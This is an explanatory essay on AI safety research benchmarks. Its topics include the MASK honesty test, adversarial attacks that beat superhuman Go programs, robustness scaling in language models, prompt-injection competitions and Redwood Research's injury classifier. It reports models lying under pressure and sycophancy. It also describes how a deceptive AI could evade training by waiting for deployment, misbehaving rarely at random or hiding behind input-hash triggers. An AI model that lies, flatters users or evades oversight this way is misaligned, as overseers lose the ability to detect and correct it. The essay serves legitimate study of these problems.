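*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for honesty. Many tests described as measuring honesty measure whether a model knows the right answer. MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. For example, a prompt might ask the model to write something for which a false statistic would be convenient. MASK separately asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with further checks for yes-or-no facts, and counts a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts its consistent neutral answer. Across 27 models, training computation correlated 87.3 per cent with accuracy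 and −59.9 per cent with honesty.

This is strong evidence that models can become more accurate without becoming more honest, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had suggested. The negative figure is less reliable. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model didn't lie, and a model with no consistent answer to the neutral questions can't be caught lying. Smaller models may therefore look more honest partly because they know less. Still, the best-known models did badly. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the least dishonest of the ten models in the main comparison, lied in 26.6 per cent.

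A rank correlation also leaves out how much the scores change. Suppose five models of increasing capability score 50.0, 50.1, 50.2, 50.3 and 50.4 out of 100 on a safety test. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the scores rise too slowly to justify waiting for scale to solve the problem. The forum user nostalgebraist raised this issue in a comment on the post by adamk and colleagues, noting that the paper mentioned the slope of the line in a diagram without explaining it. Khoja agreed that the variation in scores across models mattered. If scores hardly vary, a targeted safety method will usually stand out, and a developer can't easily pass off a larger model as a safety advance. For a bridge problem, researchers should report both the correlation and how many points models have gained from a given increase in capability.

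### The models in the sample

Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe how AI has progressed so far more than they describe the benchmarks. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually also had more safety work, which could produce a positive correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models knew more about making weapons, so capability had correlations between −81 and −88 per cent with safety scores on tests that penalise such knowledge. If developers started removing that knowledge from their best models, the correlations could become positive. Someone who wanted a benchmark to look independent of capability could also pick models that had received a lot of safety training.

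Khoja accepted most of this. He said that a correlation doesn't establish an intrinsic or causal connection, and that it depends on which capability tests and models are chosen. He defended the method as a practical starting point for predicting which problems will persist, but said it should be checked again whenever developers adopt new training methods. He thought it worked best among models trained in similar ways.

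A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can differ between base and chat models. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was 30.8 per cent for base models and −37.3 per cent for chat models. Both groups took the same capability tests but were trained differently. Khoja said that such differences were generally smaller and less consistent than the team had expected.

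Correlations can also change as models grow. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In early tests, larger models did worse because they had learned to repeat more misconceptions. The trend reversed in still larger models, and by 2024 the benchmark's correlation with general capability was 81.2 per cent for chat models and 69.7 per cent for base models. Someone who had applied the method to the early models would have recommended TruthfulQA as a problem that scale wouldn't solve. adamk and colleagues mention this change and think sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may follow the same course, although its correlation in 2024 was −66.8 per cent. If they are right, even a strongly negative correlation is a poor guide to what will remain difficult in a few years.

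Wang and colleagues came closest to repeating the exercise on newer models. They used up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and later added more. Their benchmarks were for agents, and their capability score combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Several of their correlations changed a great deal when they enlarged the sample:

| Quantities compared | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
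|---|---|---|
| MMLU score, and recognizing safe records in R-Judge | 0.85 (9 models) | 0.16 (20 models) |
| Recognizing safe records in R-Judge, and not completing harmful tasks | −0.64 (7 models) | 0.02 (18 models) |
| Capability, and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Capability, and resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

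The apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety in the second row could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The changes in the last two rows could also be due to chance. The difference between the 0.34 and the negative jailbreak correlations from 2024 doesn't show that scale has begun to help, because the prompts and models were different.

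The 2024 figures are uncertain for the same reason. If the 26 models were unrelated and capability had no connection to safety, chance would produce correlations with a standard deviation of 1/√25, or 0.2. The −28.4 per cent for GCG is therefore only weak evidence that capable models resist it less. The models were also not all unrelated, since eight were different sizes of the same Qwen-1.5 model. Chance is much less likely to explain figures like 81.5 or 97.9 per cent.

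Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores could have quite different safety scores depending on who developed them. After adjusting for capability, they found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in rank on the blackmail and leak scenarios and more than half on jailbreaks. This fits shash42's objection and gives some hope that work on these problems can improve safety at a given level of capability, though it doesn't prove that developers' safety training caused the differences.

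### Why a low correlation doesn't rule out spillover

If a safety benchmark has a low correlation with general capability across a large, varied sample of models, this suggests that the problem the benchmark measures will persist when models are only scaled up. It doesn't rule out spillover, where work on the safety problem also changes capabilities.

A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability doesn't show whether work on it will make models more capable. One of the main scores in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour, has a correlation of −49.9 per cent with general capability, so capability alone doesn't seem to make models behave better in such games. Yet work on such games can still improve general capability, as the faster text generation in *Jiminy Cricket* did. TruthfulQA has a high correlation, but a developer could raise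 a model's score with a filter that blocks a list of known misconceptions, without making the model more capable.

Measuring spillover requires an experiment on the safety method itself. Researchers could take several models of different sizes and train two copies of each, one with the method and one without, using the same amount of data and computing. They would then give both copies the same safety and capability tests. They should repeat each pair a few times, because training runs with the same setup can give different results. The capability tests should include practical tasks as well as exam questions. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the combined MMLU and GPQA score had a correlation of only 0.60 with success at multi-step customer-service tasks.

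Here is how the results might look for one pair of copies:

| | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 60 | 63 | 40 | 42 |
| With the method | 60 | 67 | 40 | 52 |

The copy trained with the method gained 7 points of capability, but 3 came from the extra training, so the spillover is 4 points. The method's effect on safety is 10 points. If 10 points of capability normally bring 5 points of safety, as in the earlier invented example, the spillover accounts for 2 of the 10 safety points, leaving a differential gain of 8. A result of "no significant spillover" would mean little if the repeated runs varied by 5 points either way. The researchers should decide beforehand how much spillover would matter and do enough runs to detect that amount.

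The researchers could also look for uses of the method outside the models tested by giving it to a second team whose only goal is to build the most capable model it can with a fixed amount of computing. If that team builds a more capable model than a similar team working without the method, the method has some value for capability research, whatever its inventors intended.

Ren and colleagues mention that safety researchers already have a convention of holding the model constant when they compare methods, but they doubt that people will keep to it. Early research on whether classifiers could cope with blurred or noisy pictures used scores that adjusted for general accuracy, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as RMS calibration error does. Such benchmarks would make safetywashing harder, but they wouldn't measure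 spillover, because a method can raise both a well-designed safety score and a capability score. Measuring spillover still requires training a second copy of the model for comparison. An organiser of a bridge problem could require this from every entrant, and on small public models it would roughly double the cost of training.

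## Superhuman Go programs: does the problem persist as systems improve?

Correlations across existing models can't show what will happen once a system is much better than people at its task. Many people have expected adversarial examples to disappear at about that point. FAR.AI noted in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the AI safety community often assumed robustness would come naturally with more capable and general systems. This is plausible, because a classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon has evidently not learned what a panda is, and a more intelligent system would presumably know. If so, the problem would go away as systems improve, and robustness would fail the persistence test.

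Researchers can test this in the board game Go because it has the two things the test needs, a system that already far outperforms people and someone trying hard to make it fail.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches ahead from the current position. People measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

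In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Unlike an image classifier, which normally trains on pictures that nobody has tampered with, a Go program trains against an opponent that is trying to win. In an idealised version of self-play, the program learns a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

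The researchers trained an adversary by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, so the researchers started it against older, weaker versions and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

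Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A Go player might dismiss this as a technicality. When the researchers added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

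They then trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a much deeper flaw. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
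|---|---|---|
| No search (patched version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it by playing normally. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games, then used the ring attack without computer help and won more than 90 per cent of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The attack worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones, which would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone.

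So great skill doesn't by itself prevent simple, disastrous mistakes. More capability can help somewhat, but giving KataGo about 2,400 times as much search reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97 to 72 per cent.

### Defences that stopped the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old adversary won none of 50 games against a network from the following May. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50 per cent more training, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

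In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and tried two more. One was an arms race, in which an adversary and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that such a network might judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings.

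| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Another ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions (May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | The last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | A newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
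| Nine-round arms race | A newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Another ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves it forbids. The attack did not involve rings, so the patch had left at least one other serious weakness.

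The transformer result is slightly weaker evidence about superhuman systems, because the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, puts that program just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 visits. But it shows that convolutional networks don't fully explain the vulnerability. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer.

The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary that usually won at 512 visits almost always lost at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports that the win rate of the attack listed at 65 per cent in the table fell to 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough variety of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program.

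For alignment, the most worrying result is how little the programs learned from their examples. People find the different rings hard to tell apart and can defend against them all equally well, and novices learn the defence easily. The defended networks trained on many rings but still lost to a new one. They had apparently learned to recognise particular attacks, much as many defences for image classifiers stopped only the attacks their designers had tried.

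### Does size help language models?

KataGo can only play Go, so a sceptic can reply that people avoid such mistakes through general understanding rather than skill at one task. Language models are a better test of that claim.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models ranging from under 8 million to 14 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly beforehand, to avoid mistaking ignorance for a lack of robustness. Without safety training, larger models were often more robust, but not reliably. In one family, larger models were much more robust when judging film reviews but no more robust when comparing the lengths of words. In spam detection, a model more than fifty times larger than another was easier to fool.

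Larger models benefited more from each example in adversarial training, although training them took more computing. They also resisted the attack better when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the prompt to slightly earlier. No model resisted the attack well when the text came at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also compared the attacker's spending with the defender's. Their results on the spam task roughly follow

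A = C · Dᵏ

where D is the computing spent on adversarial training, and A is the computing an attacker then needs to succeed 2 per cent of the time. C and k are constants for a model of a given size. For every size they tested, k was below 1. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that continued, attacking a very large model would eventually cost more than defending it. This is the best evidence for a moderate version of the sceptic's view, in which scale makes the problem easier for people who are already working on it.

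Some later results seem to support the stronger version. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gave 21 language models prompts with worked examples, some of which had the wrong labels. Among models that could do the task at all, those with more capacity generally tolerated more wrong labels. For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that each tenfold increase in size cut the success of attacks by about 13 percentage points. However, both studies tested changes such as flipped labels, masks and random noise, not attacks designed around each model's weaknesses.

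Attackers can also choose whichever working method needs the least computing. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models in one family took far more computing to attack with gradients, partly because they take more computing to run. Size gave much less protection against attacks that used ready-made templates, which need little computing. The paper also tested another model at successive stages of training. That model was most robust after learning from example answers and lost some of that protection in later stages that trained it on preferences and rewards, so a newer version of a model can be easier to attack.

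Tests of leading models suggest that a model's resistance to attack depends more on the developer's effort than on the model's general ability. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Every leading model the institute tested could outperform human experts at troubleshooting biology and chemistry experiments, yet its staff had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the expert time they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart.

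Results from 2026 fit this pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people hid instructions in material that AI agents would read. All 13 models failed at least occasionally, and a model's family and training predicted its robustness better than its capability did. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI reported that the cost of getting past the safeguards of four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. It found no broadly effective attack on the two strongest, within the limits of its testing, and said that other developers could close the gap with defences already in use. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the newest models from Google and OpenAI, tested in November, still fail a small percentage of individual attempts.

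This is fairly encouraging for anyone choosing a bridge problem. The weakness hasn't gone away by itself, but research has reduced it, so safety researchers can make a difference that larger models alone wouldn't. However, much of the recent improvement comes from filters and monitors around the model, which can make a product safer without correcting the flaw in the model itself.

### When the helper is the target

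FAR.AI argues that a main system may exploit its helpers, such as reward models. This argument depends on vulnerabilities persisting as systems improve. The Go results make the possibility more worrying, because an adversary that couldn't beat an amateur defeated a superhuman program. Developers therefore can't assume that a helper is safe from exploitation just because it is more capable than the system it supervises.

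Many proposals for alignment have this structure. FAR.AI rated the risk as high for scalable oversight, for the same reason as for ordinary reward models. It rated the risk as medium for iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model answers hard questions by consulting copies of itself and a new model learns to imitate the result. The model has no incentive to ask its copies questions they will get wrong, but one copy's mistake can spread to the other answers.

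*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) provides a little direct evidence about helpers. It tested reward models of three sizes. The middle one was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted a sentence worked better on larger models. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect that scale will make reward models robust.

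In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45 per cent chance that they would solve it later, and a 35 per cent chance that they never would. By "solved" it meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These are guesses, and they predate the recent improvement in safeguards. If they are roughly right, developers will probably have to align very powerful systems using helpers that those systems can exploit.

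How much this matters depends partly on how often people give feedback. If people keep judging the main system's latest outputs and the reward model keeps learning from those judgements, the reward model only has to be right about what the main system is currently doing. A weakness then creates some extra work for people. FAR.AI agreed that such feedback helps, but thought the main system might find new exploits faster than people could correct them, or learn to fool the people too. Researchers could measure part of this by counting how many corrections reward models of several sizes need before a newly trained system stops finding bad answers that score well.

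Weak robustness can also be useful for safety, because people can exploit a dangerous system too. If a model has secretly broken into a server, investigators might be able to trick it into revealing this, but this would not work on a perfectly robust model. Ideally, helpers would be robust and the main system would not. But a method that hardens one will often harden the other, criminals can use the same weaknesses as investigators, and a very capable system might find and repair its own. The advantage is probably short-lived, but it is a good reason to work on the robustness of helpers in particular.

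### Programs that learn in other ways

The ring attack has beaten several strong Go programs besides KataGo, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. These programs share a training method as well as a type of network, and the transformer experiment changed only the network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method, self-play, causes the vulnerability. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so its games are unlikely to expose them.

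Training a program against a population of different strategies might avoid this. So might the method behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego and approximates a strategy that no opponent could exploit. A related approach has beaten professionals at poker. Tseng and colleagues list such methods as promising but didn't test them. The Go programs were frozen during the attacks, so they couldn't learn from a defeat. A person who loses to the ring once will watch for it in the next game, and a program that kept learning might also adapt.

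KataGo's weakness shows that superhuman skill doesn't guarantee robustness, but it doesn't show that every future system will have the same weakness. Anyone who recommends a bridge problem because it persists should say which training methods the evidence covers.

Testing the untried methods could be a bridge problem. The rules of Go determine who won, so nobody has to label anything, and a weak defence can't easily pass a test against a newly trained adversary. The main obstacle is the computing required, since the ring adversary took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a V100. But the transformer misjudged ring positions even on an 11-by-11 board, which has about a third as many points as the standard one, so a student with less computing power could start there.

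## A filter for violent stories: can a robustness problem be redesigned to lead to alignment?

Most robustness problems began in computer vision or security, and people connected them with alignment later. In August 2021, Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment lab, instead started from a question about powerful AI systems and designed a robustness task that would let researchers practise on the language models of the time. The task was to ensure that a program that continues stories never writes that somebody gets hurt.

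### A system that must not fail even once

Paul Christiano, who proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, explained the question behind it in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*. He divided the risk from misaligned AI into two parts. First, an AI may be so capable that people can't tell it has done something terrible until it is too late, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Second, it may behave well while people are in control and turn on them later. Overseers who could judge every action perfectly would still face this second danger, because during training they see only the good behaviour.

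In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, who led the project, said that judging an action well may require many people or many runs of an AI system, so developers probably can't do it for every action after release. The system then has to get things right without being checked. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) named this goal high-stakes reliability, which means that a model does its ordinary task well on average and never fails catastrophically in use.

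Random checks can't establish this. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that n checks find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 checks without a failure, developers can be 95 per cent confident only that the model fails less than once in 10,000 outputs. If it then produces 100 million outputs, it could still fail nearly 10,000 times. Ziegler and colleagues had roughly this situation in mind, where people examine tens of thousands of outputs during training and the model later produces hundreds of millions.

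Developers therefore need to search for failures. Christiano suggested running an AI on huge numbers of simulated situations designed to look like real chances to cause harm. If the AI takes one of these chances, nobody gets hurt and the developers can correct it.

### The story task

In Redwood's version, a language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces a physical injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program discards the sentence and the language model writes another. A "catastrophe" occurs when a sentence that introduces an injury passes the filter.

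An attacker could write any story, so no limit like 8/255 guaranteed that the original label still applied. Redwood instead paid contractors to decide whether each sentence contained an injury, under rules that excluded damage to skeletons and robots. Redwood Research reported in an early description of the project that the contractors had to ask about vampires and the Terminator.

This made the problem more realistic and much more expensive. For one test set, two people labelled each of 100,033 story excerpts, and a third settled disagreements. It also made automatic attacks less useful, because a program that swaps words to fool the classifier may accidentally remove the injury. As Ziegler pointed out, a model that could reliably notice this would itself have been a better classifier.

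The team also measured how the filter affected the quality of the stories, because a filter that rejects every sentence is safe but useless. They set the threshold at about 0.2 per cent, which meant rejecting roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones about 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality. Being this strict reduced quality so little because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Ziegler agreed with Filan that it would probably hurt performance more in a task like Go, where few moves are good.

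### Three rounds of attack

Contractors first wrote stories by hand, watching the classifier's score to see whether they were getting closer to fooling it. Redwood then had GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrase the successful stories, and people checked whether the new versions still contained injuries. For the last round, Redwood built a tool that used the same kind of gradient as the panda attack to highlight the words that most affected the score. The tool also offered replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score, and the contractor chose ones that kept the injury.

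These rounds produced 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, removing an equal number of ordinary excerpts so that a later classifier couldn't do better merely by having more data.

Finding a new failure then took contractors about twice as long:

| Average time to find a failure | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
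|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The error rate on ordinary stories didn't measurably change. Of 2,447 injuries in the test set, the original and final classifiers each missed two, and one of the classifiers in between missed three. The test could hardly have shown an improvement, because with only two misses the true rate could be from about 0.01 to 0.3 per cent.

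A low rate of misses can also hide a much higher rate of bad endings for some stories. Suppose that a share q of the sentences the language model writes for a given story contain injuries, the classifier misses a share m of those, and it accepts a share r of the harmless ones. Because the program keeps trying until the classifier accepts something, the chance that the final sentence contains an injury is

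qm / (qm + (1 − q)r)

Suppose the classifier passes 0.1 per cent of injurious sentences (m) and 75 per cent of harmless ones (r). In a quiet scene where 2 per cent of the sentences are injurious, the chance that a passed sentence is injurious is about 0.003 per cent. In a sword fight where 95 per cent of the sentences are injurious, the same classifier gives a chance of about 2.5 per cent, roughly 900 times as high. The team noticed this problem only after collecting the test data, and corrected for it by giving more weight to violent prompts.

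### "Too positive"

Redwood Research reported its results in a blog post in May 2022. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that September, it called the post's tone "too positive" and regretted giving a misleading impression. The team had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed. But failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training hadn't made them rarer.

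It hadn't removed the worst failures either. After the paper was published, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by nonsense about patrol vehicles. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 per cent, low enough to let the sentence through.

The contractors' failures were milder because of their instructions. Redwood had asked them to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely noticeable. In one example against the final classifier, a character in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. The exploding eyes suggest that the late examples were mild because the contractors weren't looking for anything worse, although the mildness looked like a sign of robustness when the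 paper came out.

Even the doubled search time may overstate the gain. The team retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could keep repeating tricks that worked. Redwood suspected that the classifier had learned to give riskier ratings to text in the style of these attacks, without getting better at recognising injuries in other text. At an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent, the final classifier rated more than 99 per cent of the tool-assisted examples it hadn't trained on as harmless, although most of them did contain injuries. Nearly all of its detections depended on the much stricter threshold that the team actually used.

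This resembles the image defences that stopped only the attacks their designers had tried, but here the designers exposed the weakness themselves within months. They also said they hadn't shown that the approach fails, since poor choices in training could explain the result. They were right to say so, but the uncertainty points to a fault in the design. Participants should learn something from a good bridge problem even when they fail, and here it was unclear whether the method, the small models or the instructions to contractors caused the failure.

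### Honest mistakes

Redwood's most important second thought was about the kind of failure it had studied. The classifier usually let an injury through because its reading comprehension was too weak. In an early example, priests aim deadly spells at a character named Fil, and the next sentences are "A few did. And they were successful." A weak model may not infer that Fil was hurt. That error doesn't come from a goal of hurting Fil, and a larger model would probably avoid it.

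*Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a popular account of the project on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats poor understanding of the world as a problem that solves itself, since an AI smart enough to be dangerous probably understands the world well. It remains uncertain whether the AI will learn the boundaries of what people want. (The title mentions Alex Rider because Redwood picked its training stories in alphabetical order, and most happened to be about him.)

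It can be hard to tell these problems apart from a model's behavior. The forum post *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* gives the example of a model that doesn't count a shooting as an injury. The model may not know that bullets hurt people. It may know, but think that people care only about swords and knives because those caused nearly all the injuries in its training data. Or it may know exactly what people want and be pursuing some other goal. The post suggests asking whether greater capability would make the problem better or worse. A more capable model would know that bullets hurt people, and it probably wouldn't make the mistake about swords, since it would be better at guessing what people mean, but if it had another goal, it would only be more dangerous.

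Redwood had worried about this from the start. It first planned to ignore a failure if the story-writing model couldn't recognize the injury either, but the published task counted every injury the classifier missed. A team could therefore have improved its score by using a bigger classifier while learning almost nothing about alignment.

The retrospective proposes studying "competent catastrophes", failures that a model can produce only because it is capable. Redwood could have counted only injuries that the new sentence vividly describes, and trained the story-writing model itself to avoid them. A very weak model would then almost never fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some skill. A model skilled enough to fail should also be able to learn to leave such descriptions out. Ziegler also wanted to define catastrophe narrowly for the final test and more widely for training, to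 leave a safety margin. But even these changes wouldn't have required the model to act deliberately.

### What the filter had in common with a scheming system

Ziegler connected each of the project's two measurements to a strategy that a deceptive AI might use. The AI might wait for a clear sign that its training is over, and searching for unusual inputs that cause failures is practice for catching this. If it can't tell training from real use, it might instead misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably get through training without being caught. The miss rate on ordinary stories corresponds to this second strategy.

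The comparison also shows how much easier the story filter was to test. Filan recalled an example from the paper in which a model misbehaves only when a hash of its input, a calculation that scrambles the input into a string of bits, begins with 80 zeros. That happens about once in 10²⁴ inputs, so a tester who tried a billion inputs a second would need around 38 million years to find one. The story filter's failures were not deliberately hidden like this, so contractors could find them by making small changes and watching the score.

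Filan also suggested that a system might steer events into a situation it never encountered in training and fail only there. Ziegler replied that overseers should count the steering itself as a failure and stop it. That makes sense, but it brings back the problem of oversight. Redwood had deliberately left that problem out of the story task by choosing injuries, which people without special training could recognise.

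The task did keep several useful features of the real problem. Failures were rare, any input might cause one, human judgement was expensive, and safety had to be weighed against the quality of the work. The high stakes were stipulated, since a missed injury harmed nobody, but treating them as real changed what people worked on. Redwood considered two misses in 2,447 too many, whereas academic researchers could publish an image defence that failed on half of attacked pictures.

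A newcomer to such a task could spend years on the familiar engineering problems that come first, such as finding stronger attacks and retraining more often, before reaching any question about alignment. Redwood's team went on to ask which failures are evidence of misalignment, but they were already alignment researchers and had chosen the task with that question in mind. A contestant who saw only a leaderboard would probably train a larger classifier. Redwood's proposed changes would help newcomers even more than they would have helped Redwood, because a contestant could no longer win just by making the model understand more.

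Redwood next turned to simpler tasks where a program could recognise failures, so experiments no longer had to wait for contractors. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled also working on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker may describe a dangerous situation instead of producing an exact input, but that work "didn't go anywhere". Redwood then worked for a time on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, before developing AI control, which aims to prevent an AI from doing serious harm even if it is trying to.

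Control research assumes that the AI is working against the researchers, which the story task did not. Like the story task, the first major control project concerned cases where even a few failures would be too many. Crediting the story filter with control research would be too generous, because Shlegeris and Greenblatt trace the idea of control to a conversation about what a developer should do if it had to align powerful AI immediately. But Redwood Research now lists AI control and tests for strategic deception as main areas of its work, and both are about systems with aims of their own.

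### Does fixing visible failures hide the others?

The researcher Alex Ray has seen whole rooms of conference posters on small-change robustness that claimed to help AI safety, and thinks nearly all of them were wrong. Ray has two objections to adversarial training that would apply even without the small-change rule. First, it mainly makes models more capable, because developers find obvious errors and train until the model stops making them. Second, once developers have fixed every failure they can see, only the ones they can't see remain.

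The first objection is right about honest mistakes. A classifier that learns what happened to Fil gets better at understanding stories, and Hendrycks reported that training language models on handwritten adversarial examples had a similar effect. But adversarial training has usually made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, and Redwood's final classifier was about as accurate on ordinary stories as the original. The amount of capability a method adds seems to depend on which failures it corrects. Training a model not to use an ability it already has should add much less capability than teaching it something new, which is another reason to study competent catastrophes.

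The second objection is more serious. Imagine a model with 100 kinds of failure, of which testers can find 60. If they train on all 60 and the training works, their next search finds nothing, and nobody has any warning of the 40 kinds that remain.

The best reply is to correct only some of the failures and use the rest as evidence. Suppose the testers train on 30 kinds of failure and hold back the other 30. If the held-back failures disappear too, the training has had a broader effect and may have removed some of the hidden ones. If they persist, the hidden ones probably do as well. Christiano made the related point that developers may not want to train on the failures they find but certainly want to know about them. Finding one failure in a deceptive model could be enough to stop its release. *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* notes that the failure doesn't have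 to be harmful, as long as it reveals the deception.

Developers can also try to train against failures without finding inputs that cause them. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the numbers inside the network while it runs. Results in the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* suggest that this makes models robust to a wider range of problems than ordinary adversarial training does.

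None of this fully answers Ray. Failures that testers hold back are still ones they could find, and a model that fails only on a particular hash might pass every such test. Ray accepts that adversarial training has some place in machine learning and says that evidence about whether it reduces the total number of failures would be persuasive. Researchers could collect some of that evidence by having one team plant failures in a small model, some harder to find than others, and a second team train the model against whatever failures it finds. The first team would then check how many of the undiscovered failures survived.

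## Learning from human feedback: what if a problem leads onward but also raises capability?

Unlike Redwood's story filter, research on learning from human feedback brings newcomers to alignment questions quickly, because the method stops working when people can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones. But it also helped turn language models into popular products, and for that reason some people who worry about AI think it did more harm than good.

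### From ratings to scalable oversight

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. The reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs. If it gives an output a score of r, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means a chance of 88 per cent.

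Christiano, who later proposed the story task, worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He expected simple versions to run into trouble eventually, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions. But a working version gave machine-learning researchers something to study. Before 2017, most of those he talked to thought that learning from human judgements would be too expensive to work at all, so they weren't interested in how it might fail later.

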